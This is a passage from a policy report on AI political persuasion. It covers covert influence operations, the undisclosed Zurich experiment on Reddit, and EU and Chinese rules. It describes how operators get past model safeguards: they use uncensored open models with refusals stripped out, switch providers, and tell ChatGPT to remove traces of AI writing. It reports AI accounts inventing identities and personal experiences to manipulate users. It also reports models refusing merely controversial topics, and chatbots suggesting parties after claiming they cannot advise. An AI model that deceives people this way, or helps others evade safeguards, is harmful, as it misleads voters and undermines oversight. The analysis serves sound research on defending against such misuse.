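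People can avoid the safeguards on hosted models by downloading a somewhat less persuasive model and running it themselves. Even perfect safeguards therefore can't reduce their persuasive power by more than the difference between the two models. The safeguards do more against people who lack the skill or patience to run their own model, who probably include many small fraudsters and local troublemakers.

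### Lawful users who are turned away

Refusals also burden lawful campaigners. OpenAI's ban prevents a campaign from using AI to reach many people. It has little to do with how persuasive a message is, since a campaign may still ask ChatGPT for a brilliant speech. The limit on reach hampers influence operations but also small campaigns, because five volunteers supporting a ballot measure to save a library can't pay staff to write to 50,000 voters as a rich party can.

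The volunteers can, however, go to another company. Anthropic now permits honest campaigning, and open models are free to download, so OpenAI's ban alone probably just inconveniences them. If every major provider adopted the same ban, or a legislature required it, they would have to run a model themselves or do without. Differences between companies' rules therefore limit the damage that any one company's mistakes can do to lawful users. They also weaken each ban, since a dishonest campaign can switch providers just as easily.

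Caution built into a model also affects people who aren't campaigning. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, only o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused some topics that were merely controversial, and all three were among the models that refused most reliably to promote violence. A teacher who wants the best case for each side of a debate on vaccine rules needs a model that will argue for both, and so does a charity preparing its staff for hostile questions.

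The results suggest that a company can train a model to refuse to recruit for terrorists but still help with a school debate. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always refused the plainly harmful requests without avoiding controversial topics. Anthropic's later models responded appropriately to almost all of the 300 legitimate election requests, which included writing campaign material. However, Anthropic chose those requests itself, so they may be easier than what real campaigners ask for.

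In the harder cases, an honest request and a dishonest one use the same words, so the company has to look at who the customer is. Rijo reports that Anthropic's policy already lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar scheme could give a registered charity or party access to bulk messaging in return for proof of identity and stored transcripts. It would need to be cheap and quick enough for the library's five volunteers, who might have only a few weeks before the vote.

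## Covert influence operations and an undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Governments and their contractors already use AI in covert influence operations. Some run models on their own servers, while others use ChatGPT until OpenAI closes their accounts. When investigators could check an operation's audience, it was usually small. Most of the exceptions reached people through a newspaper, politician or popular account that already had an audience.

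### CopyCop's uncensored models

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future attributes it to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who very likely has help from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Many pose as local newspapers in the United States, France and Germany.

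Dougan doesn't need an account with an AI company. He appears to use one of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, modified to remove the trained refusals. Both are closely related to the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan complained that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train one on.

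CopyCop operated independently of AI companies, but removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the network published some of its model's remarks by mistake. One article included the model's statement that it could not visit websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023. An "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Recorded Future also traced the network through shared servers and batches of website registrations. In an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script for running local models.

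The AI-written articles are mostly filler to make a website look like a working newspaper until the operators need it for a fabricated story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received a mention on social media. In 2024 Recorded Future had likewise found that the AI-generated articles got almost no amplification, and that people had probably written the more targeted articles. But according to Recorded Future, the fabricated stories, which include deepfake videos of supposed whistleblowers, regularly attract many real users with the help of pro-Russian influencers.

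### Operators who stayed on ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, but people there reach it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. On 8 October 2026 the company announced that it had banned another group of Russian accounts and some from Iran, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Russians ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. According to those reports, they impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a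 Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads. That was its highest rating yet, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. But AI seems to have contributed little to the operation's success. The schools believed a false letterhead, and calling the real education authority would have protected them better than a persuasive chatbot arguing for Ukraine.

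Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that the operators' use of ChatGPT for paperwork also helped OpenAI catch them. The paperwork is unreliable evidence of what they achieved, because they had asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for.

The operators of the Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of political comments, which attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire. Such firms had used hosted models before. For example, Anthropic (2025) banned an operator who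 used Claude to run more than a hundred social media accounts for paying clients.

In an earlier case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province and experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models.

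The refusal did not stop the campaign, but its audience was tiny. The most popular YouTube video OpenAI found from the campaign had four views. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

The record the user left behind was more useful than the refusal because it led investigators to fake accounts, hashtags and a website on other companies' platforms. Anthropic, which described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, similarly wrote that social media companies can detect an operation once its posts circulate, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built," as quoted by WDBO.

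Operators could avoid this scrutiny by running open models themselves. The security researcher Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, expects professionals to do so because hosted use is too easy to detect or disrupt. Many evidently still use hosted models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to campaign against American data centres, although capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI couldn't explain the choice, but convenience is a plausible reason.

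### GoLaxy's personas

The Beijing company GoLaxy seems to have planned something closer to the AI conversations that researchers have tested. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, which the New York Times first reported on in August 2025. Goldstein made sense of the documents by feeding blocks of Mandarin text into an AI model, according to The Record.

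According to Benson and Goldstein's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), the files show that GoLaxy collects social media data to profile people, then uses AI personas to engage and manipulate them, adapting as it goes. SC Media reports that GoLaxy's tools include DeepSeek. The company calls its main product the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

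There is less evidence about what GoLaxy has done with the system. The Vanderbilt researchers say the company has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. According to the essay by Goldstein and Benson reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy told the New York Times that it had not built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and that it did not answer to any government.

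Accounts of GoLaxy's American activities also differ. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* states that the system "targeted" 117 members of Congress, whereas Firstpost says the company collected data on lawmakers. Collecting data on lawmakers doesn't show that the company ever used a persona to contact them. The documents also present a product that GoLaxy wanted to sell, so they are better evidence of what it hoped to do than of whom it reached.

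### What the evaders gained

OpenAI has published audience figures for several operations. The table lists five that used ChatGPT, alongside the Chinese user's wider programme. The information on the fake institute comes from Avcıoğlu (2026), *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*, and the information on the newsreader videos comes from OpenAI (2025).

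| Operation | Observed audience |
|---|---|
| Chinese police programme, over 50,000 posts on Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts got more than 300 shares or comments, by the operator's count |
| Chinese posts against American data centres | Little or no engagement on most posts |
| Russian campaign in Africa | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page and almost none on three others, but articles on real news sites |
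| Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles in regional news outlets |
| Fake institute promoting Russia | Few views for most posts, though some linked Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers |
| Videos with an AI newsreader | An average of 5,100 views on YouTube, with no sign that anyone shared them |

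One Russian operation came close to a natural experiment on reach. A ChatGPT user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. The posts weren't identical, but slight differences in wording are unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

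The evasion argument is therefore right about access, since neither company rules nor national borders kept these operators from capable models. Its conclusion that limits let evaders win has much less support. With the worked example's figures for persuasive power, an evader with less than about 82% of the honest side's reach has a smaller total effect, even if nobody removes any of its accounts. Most of the operations in the table probably had far less reach than that. They also mostly published posts and articles rather than holding the back-and-forth conversations in which AI has beaten human experts.

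Harassment is different because it can succeed by reaching only one person. The Chinese user described over 100 tactics for silencing critics, such as spreading a fake obituary of a living dissident. Operators also claimed to have provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account. Allowing everyone else to use persuasive AI would not have helped him.

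Fraudsters do use chatbots to talk to their targets. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men, who then chatted with an AI posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators using ChatGPT later took over and pressed the men for larger and larger payments. The fraudsters' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Paid advertising gave them the reach that most of the political operations lacked.

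### Undisclosed AI on a debate forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly ran 34 AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView to test AI persuasion. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed automation. A surviving archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts, spread over 1,515 discussions.

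Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the system worked. It wrote comments in one of three ways:

- **Generic:** a general-purpose model wrote the reply.
- **Personalised:** the model also received guesses about the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had drawn from the user's earlier posts.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after further training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

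For the first two, the team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Each time, the system wrote 16 replies, an AI judge compared them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. The tournament resembles the selection method that made the small Llama model more persuasive. The researchers told at least some of the AI accounts to ignore ethical considerations.

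Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. The accounts in the archive posted an average of 46 comments each, so if those totals are typical, roughly one comment in four to eight earned a delta. That rate is high, but these users had asked strangers to change their minds. A delta is also a public gesture and is hard to compare with points on an agreement scale.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after finishing it. The moderators told their users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The draft paper was withdrawn from circulation, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit also let the moderators release the comments, which allowed Jaidka and Ahmed to study them.

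They found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity for the writer and 46% referred to the identity of the user or a group. The false identities included trauma survivors and professionals. In one discussion about democracy, an AI account said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which an AI account doesn't have, and 75% cited outside authorities such as research or laws. Only 4% mentioned formal credentials.

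The comments also often appealed to mental shortcuts. In 44% of them, a vivid case was used to suggest that something was common. Jaidka and Ahmed call several such biases especially prevalent, but each appeared in fewer than half of the comments, and confirmation bias appeared in 24%. An AI model labelled the comments. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the labels about 95% of the time, but the same sample had been used to refine the model's instructions. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts cited authorities and disagreed far more than people on the forum usually do, but they base this on earlier studies, not on human comments from the same discussions.

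The invented experiences are the clearest evidence of manipulation because they are false, whatever theory of bias one holds. But a moderator can recognise that they are false only if she already knows that a machine wrote them.

### A ban that depends on detection

The researchers broke a clear forum rule more than 1,500 times before telling the moderators about the experiment. The rule still had some force afterwards because the researchers had jobs and answered to a university. A foreign intelligence officer would not have written to the moderators or cared about a warning from an ethics committee.

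Detecting AI text is difficult partly because people write most of the text being checked. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 comments, of which 1,500 come from covert AI accounts. A detector that catches 90% of the AI comments and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones would flag 1,350 AI comments and 1,970 human ones. A moderator who deleted everything it flagged would therefore remove more human comments than AI comments. The unusual number of cited authorities in the Zurich comments might help a detector, but articulate humans cite authorities too, and an operator can ask for a different style. OpenAI caught several operators telling ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. The Russians behind the fake institute asked it to remove clues that they spoke Russian.

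Platforms have better evidence of covert operations than the wording of posts. The supposed Argentine news pages that defended the cult leader had managers in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The campaign against Takaichi used accounts created within days of each other that posted the same rare hashtag. Such patterns reveal coordination whether a person or a machine wrote the posts, so a ban on networks of fake accounts is easier to enforce than a ban on undisclosed AI. The ban on fake networks is less effective against someone who patiently runs a few accounts and uses each to argue with different people about different subjects.

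Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules are enough and want independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. Auditors could examine a company's chatbot before release, but they could not examine a covert operator's system until someone had found it.

### The operations nobody finds

Known operations may be a poor sample of all operations. Suppose 20 careless operations reach 1,000 people each and have an 80% chance of exposure, while ten careful ones reach 100,000 each and have a 10% chance. On average, investigators would find 16 careless operations and one careful one. Those 17 would have an average audience of about 6,800, compared with 34,000 for all 30.

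A larger audience can also make an operation easier for journalists and platforms to notice. If this raised the careful operations' chance of exposure to 50%, the average for known operations would be about 24,600, which is much closer to the truth. Nobody knows which set of numbers is more realistic.

The people who publish the cases also choose which ones to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, which should make the record look more alarming than typical misuse. OpenAI has a commercial interest when it reports on foreign criticism of data centres. Providers see only their own customers, and both they and outside investigators can misjudge an operation's success. OpenAI revised its view of the newsreader operation after other researchers showed that the operation's supposed partnerships with British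 websites were probably fictional.

Neither GoLaxy nor the Zurich experiment came to light through a provider's monitoring. A leak exposed GoLaxy, and the Zurich researchers reported themselves. GoLaxy had more ambitious plans than most operations that providers have caught, and the Zurich experiment changed some minds in a forum that was supposed to be free of bots. Two cases can't establish how many others exist, but they are a good reason not to treat the low view counts in provider reports as typical of competent operators. But a covert operation large enough to shift national opinion would have to talk to a lot of people, and some would probably notice something odd.

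### American law and operators abroad

American prosecutors already pursue foreign operators with laws that are not specific to AI. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed network of AI-generated personas on X, including a supposed American, Sue Williamson. The Regulatory Review lists three main tools. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many American sanctions, lets the government block dealings with foreign threats. Money-laundering law applies to the payments behind an operation. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose that work.

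Under these laws, prosecutors can build a case on a payment or a hidden sponsor without proving that a machine wrote the posts or that anyone believed them. Getting hold of the defendant is harder. The Washington Post described Dougan's links to the GRU in October 2024, and CopyCop went on to build its 300 new websites the following year.

The Regulatory Review mainly criticizes this enforcement for proceeding case by case, after the damage is done, and leaving the infrastructure of influence operations in place. No single agency is responsible for all of these operations. The Regulatory Review argues that the Federal Election Commission has authority over candidates and their agents, but not over foreign states and private firms that run personas from abroad. Some states require automated accounts to identify themselves, but the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge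 state AI laws. Congress lacks basic figures on how common bots are, and in October 2025 some members wrote to social media companies to ask for them.

A new law requiring bots to identify themselves would do little about CopyCop, whose operators already conceal the rest of the operation. Duties on American businesses look more promising. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's 35 sites for American readers almost certainly shared one server address belonging to Akamai, and that most also used Cloudflare's services. Both companies are American, so American courts have jurisdiction over them wherever Dougan lives and whichever model he runs.

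Such a law would need to target covert foreign control, because American courts strongly protect anonymous political speech and an American may legally publish the same opinions about Ukraine. Investigators would first have to prove who was behind each site. They would also have to keep finding the sites, since CopyCop has begun to keep copies at other addresses.

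## The bans on manipulative AI in the European Union and China

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into harmful decisions, whoever runs them. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban is narrow, and a campaign chatbot that misleads voters with carefully chosen facts probably falls outside it. A separate EU law on political advertising has so far had a more visible effect on campaigns, because Google and Meta responded by refusing to carry any political ads in the EU. China controls chatbots more tightly, and in July 2026 it added rules on how they may treat users' feelings.

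### The four conditions of Article 5

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
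4. The result is significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

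Suppose the wealth-tax campaign runs its chatbot in an EU country before a referendum, and a retired nurse there has the conversation described earlier. The chatbot gives her a true revenue estimate, leaves out an equally credible lower one, and asks how long she waited for her last hospital appointment. The first condition is met because the ban covers both the company that supplies a system and the campaign that uses it. Article 5 also applies to developers who release a system under an open-source licence.

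The second condition is harder to judge. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly for anyone to notice, work below conscious awareness, and a text chat contains none. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice. The question about the hospital might count as manipulative if the chatbot asks it because angry people are easier to win over. The ban can apply even if nobody at the campaign planned this, because it also covers systems that learned to manipulate during training.

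Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. Everything the nurse heard was true, but the European Commission borrows the principle from EU consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. A regulator could argue that leaving out the lower estimate distorted the nurse's decision. The campaign's lawyers would reply that the guidelines allow lawful persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason. They would have a better case if the chatbot had told the nurse who it was working for, because under the guidelines, a lawful persuader should be open about its aims.

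The third condition is that the influence must be substantial. Investigators normally consider the average person in the group that the system targets, though they can consider one individual if the messages are highly personalised. They don't have to prove that anyone changed a vote, only that the system could have this kind of effect. Persuasion experiments would be of limited help. A shift of 10 points shows that the chatbot influenced people, but a fair argument can also move people that much without impairing their judgement. A more useful test would be to show persuaded voters the missing estimate and count how many change back.

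The nurse's case most clearly fails the fourth condition. The guidelines describe mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. The nurse would pay nothing under the new tax, and a conversation about waiting times is unlikely to damage her health. Owners of large fortunes would lose money if the tax passed, but a regulator who counted that as harm would be treating the result of a lawful vote as an injury.

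Damage to the referendum itself is a more plausible candidate. The guidelines mention elections as a sensitive setting in which false output could have serious consequences, but they discuss harm to society mostly as an addition to harm suffered by individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* observes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because violations carry the highest fines in the AI Act.

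The answer would change if the chatbot persuaded the nurse to move her savings into a fraudulent fund to protect them from the tax. She would then suffer a serious financial loss, and all four conditions would probably hold. Article 5 is much better suited to cases like this, or to a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm, than to political persuasion. Fraud was already illegal, but the ban also requires a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable manipulation. The company cannot simply blame the customer who misused the chatbot.

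### Campaign chatbots as high-risk systems

The campaign is more likely to fall under a different part of the AI Act, which allows "high-risk" systems but regulates them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives almost exactly this example, a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters through simulated dialogue. The draft describes political influencing as legitimate as long as it complies with the law. The chatbot's provider would have to assess and reduce its risks, make sure it performs accurately, and arrange for human oversight. These duties would apply whether a party or an advocacy group ran the chatbot, and whether or not it changed any votes.

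Legislators postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver is not high-risk, because voters have no direct contact with its output. A campaign might try to exploit this by having volunteers paste AI-written replies into their chats with voters. A regulator could object that someone who pastes 200 replies an hour isn't reviewing them, but would have to find out how the volunteers were working.

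General-purpose assistants could also be classed as high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) interprets the draft as treating an assistant like a dedicated voting-advice tool if it lacks safeguards against giving voting advice. An assistant stays outside the category if it refuses to give such advice, or if it sticks to neutral facts such as polling times and links to the parties' websites. The organisation welcomes the rule but complains that it is hard to find in the draft and that its scope is unclear. A cautious company would probably make its assistant refuse more political questions than the law requires.

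These rules would do little about covert operations, and the Commission doesn't claim they would. The draft leaves foreign interference to other laws and describes the AI Act as a product-safety law for systems that people use legitimately. A covert operation like CopyCop won't file a risk assessment, so the compliance costs fall on honest campaigns, as predicted in the evasion argument. But an honest campaign could still use its chatbot, so it would give up far less than under a ban. A small party might buy a compliant chatbot from a supplier that had already done most of the paperwork.

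### Duties on the largest models

The AI Act also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code covers models that could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A developer following it therefore has to consider large-scale political persuasion even if no individual voter suffers the kind of harm that Article 5 requires.

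OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list of tracked risks, but it signed the code a few months later, so it still has to assess that risk for the models it offers in Europe. However, the code lets each developer propose how much risk is acceptable, which leaves OpenAI to decide how persuasive a model may be before it is too dangerous.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do little about small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which fall well below the scale at which the systemic-risk duties normally begin.

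National authorities enforce Article 5 and have been able to do so since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this system highly fragmented. A chatbot company could face regulators in 27 countries, some with much more money and expertise than others.

### What happened when the ads stopped

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, permits political ads but requires them to carry information about who is behind them and how they are targeted. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people supplied and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as religion or ethnicity.

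Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025). Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in a statement that Cnam's *Présentation de l’équipe sur les publicités politiques en ligne* (2025) reproduces. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) gives more specific reasons. Meta could not guarantee that its targeting system was free of sensitive data, and it did not want to ask a few hundred million Europeans for consent. A mistake could have cost it up to 6% of its global revenue, and political ads earned too little to justify that risk.

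The companies' withdrawal affected more than election campaigns. Euronews (2025) reported that think tanks and charities would also be unable to sponsor posts meant to influence legislation. Who Targets Me expected local candidates to suffer, since someone campaigning to keep a library open could previously reach the right neighbourhood for a few hundred euros. It also worried about the effect on governments that advertise vaccination programmes.

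Hungary held one of the first national elections after the withdrawal, in April 2026, and Viktor Orbán's ruling party, Fidesz, which had dominated online advertising, lost the most paid reach. Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, or 87% of all such spending in the country, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026).

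Fidesz then tried to get round the ban. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates ran those ads in January 2026. Over January and February, Political Capital found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms, 456 of them from Fidesz or its affiliates, according to the University of Agder's *Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory*. Some advertisers disguised their message. One cartoon showed a fox warning the animals along the river Tisza about a property tax, a warning viewers could connect with the opposition party, which is also called Tisza.

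Some operators also got around ad removals by reposting the same videos. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues followed a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"), which ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta kept removing ads, but in 96% of cases the operators published the same video again that day or the next. Meta's system apparently treated each ad as a new case and never acted against the repeated posting. Google did worse, removing none of the 15 ads that researchers reported to it.

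Fidesz's share of the ads is a misleading measure of its advantage. Nearly all the known ads after the ban came from its side, as the evasion argument predicts, but the market was much smaller. Before the ban, Fidesz outspent everyone else by nearly €8 million in nine months. Researchers can't measure the change exactly, partly because they can see only the ads that Meta eventually recognised as political, and some of those reached hundreds of thousands of people. Still, Political Capital found that most ads disappeared. The ban therefore probably reduced Fidesz's reach far more than the opposition's, even though Fidesz was the main evader, because Fidesz had been buying so much advertising before.

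Fidesz looked for other ways to reach voters. Its "Fight Club", a Facebook group of about 60,000 supporters, coordinated likes and comments, but Political Capital judged the effect modest. Journalists also found around 2,000 fake pages and profiles promoting Fidesz politicians. Candidates of the opposition party Tisza still got twice as many reactions to their posts, despite posting less often. Who Targets Me had expected Orbán's message to still reach plenty of people without ads, which was at best half right. Fidesz lost power after 16 years, but this evidence doesn't show that the lack of ads decided the result.

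In Germany the withdrawal affected some parties more than others. Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparent political advertising, reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* that parties and other groups spent around €14 million on political ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of that, or less than €400,000. The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats about five times as much each. When the ads stopped, the AfD had little to lose and could still rely on sympathetic influencers and on feeds that reward emotional posts. Who Targets Me believes this probably helped the AfD in the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. Its figures measure spending rather than votes, so they don't show how much the ads had helped the parties that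 bought them.

Parties that represent minorities may find ads especially hard to replace. Denk, a Dutch party with many supporters from minority communities, used to find voters through their interest in Arabic pop music or Turkish television dramas, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025). Its head of communications said the ads had created a level playing field that was now gone. According to EUobserver, the withdrawal also made campaigns harder to study, because researchers had used the companies' ad records to see who paid for which message.

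For AI persuasion, the most important effect may be on recruitment. Chen and colleagues found people to talk with their political chatbot by buying ads on Meta. A European campaign can no longer openly do that on the two biggest advertising platforms, so it would struggle to reach strangers even with a legal chatbot. Voters already bring questions to assistants such as ChatGPT, so those assistants can reach them without ads.

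The episode also shows that disclosure rules can have nearly the same effect as a ban. Legislators wanted political ads to be more transparent, but the companies found compliance too expensive for such a small business. AI companies might likewise decide that answering election questions isn't worth the expense once the high-risk rules apply.

### When voters ask a chatbot for advice

Some voters now ask a chatbot which party to choose. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Nearly 5% of British voters had done so before local elections in May 2026.

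The Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before the October election and warned voters not to rely on them. The chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and rarely recommended parties in the political centre. The authority's second study, before the municipal elections of March 2026, found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information, since local parties get less press coverage and may publish less detailed programmes.

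These chatbots' advice could be skewed without anyone instructing them to favour a party. Article 5 would be a poor remedy, because a gap in a model's training data is not a manipulative technique, and a voter who picks the wrong party has not obviously suffered significant harm. But this kind of bias is much easier to detect than a one-sided argument. An auditor could write equal numbers of voter profiles to match each of the 15 parties, then count the chatbot's first choices. Any two parties should together receive about 13% of them. If two parties received half, the auditor would have good evidence of a problem without needing a theory of manipulation.

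Brazil's electoral court chose a simpler rule in March 2026 and banned all voting advice from chatbots. Erikson thinks this goes too far. Conventional voting-advice websites attract educated people who are already interested in politics, whereas a chatbot can explain the choices to someone who would never read a manifesto. She would rather have companies publish a policy on election questions and submit to independent audits. A ban may also be hard to enforce. In her testing, chatbots recommended candidates after learning very little about her, and she notes that ChatGPT and Claude often state that they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party.

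Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could support such audits. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including deliberate manipulation of those services. The Commission designated ChatGPT under this law in 2026. The Act suits skewed voting advice better than Article 5 does, because it covers how a service works across millions of conversations and does not depend on finding one seriously harmed user. Its weakness is enforcement. Google and Meta have had the same duties for years, and Voltsichina and colleagues think the companies' failures in Hungary justify an investigation.

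### China's rules on content and companions

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services are mainly about content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A chatbot can break these rules with an accurate statement or a fair argument, so they restrict opinions more than manipulation.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published newer draft rules that are closer to what Europeans mean by manipulation. They cover AI that behaves like a person and engages its users emotionally. The draft forbade emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered this a significant expansion because the draft dealt with addiction and other psychological harms, whereas earlier Chinese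 regulation had concentrated on extending internet censorship to AI.

The administration and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that prompted the measures. Companion services may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or triggers extreme emotional reactions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*).

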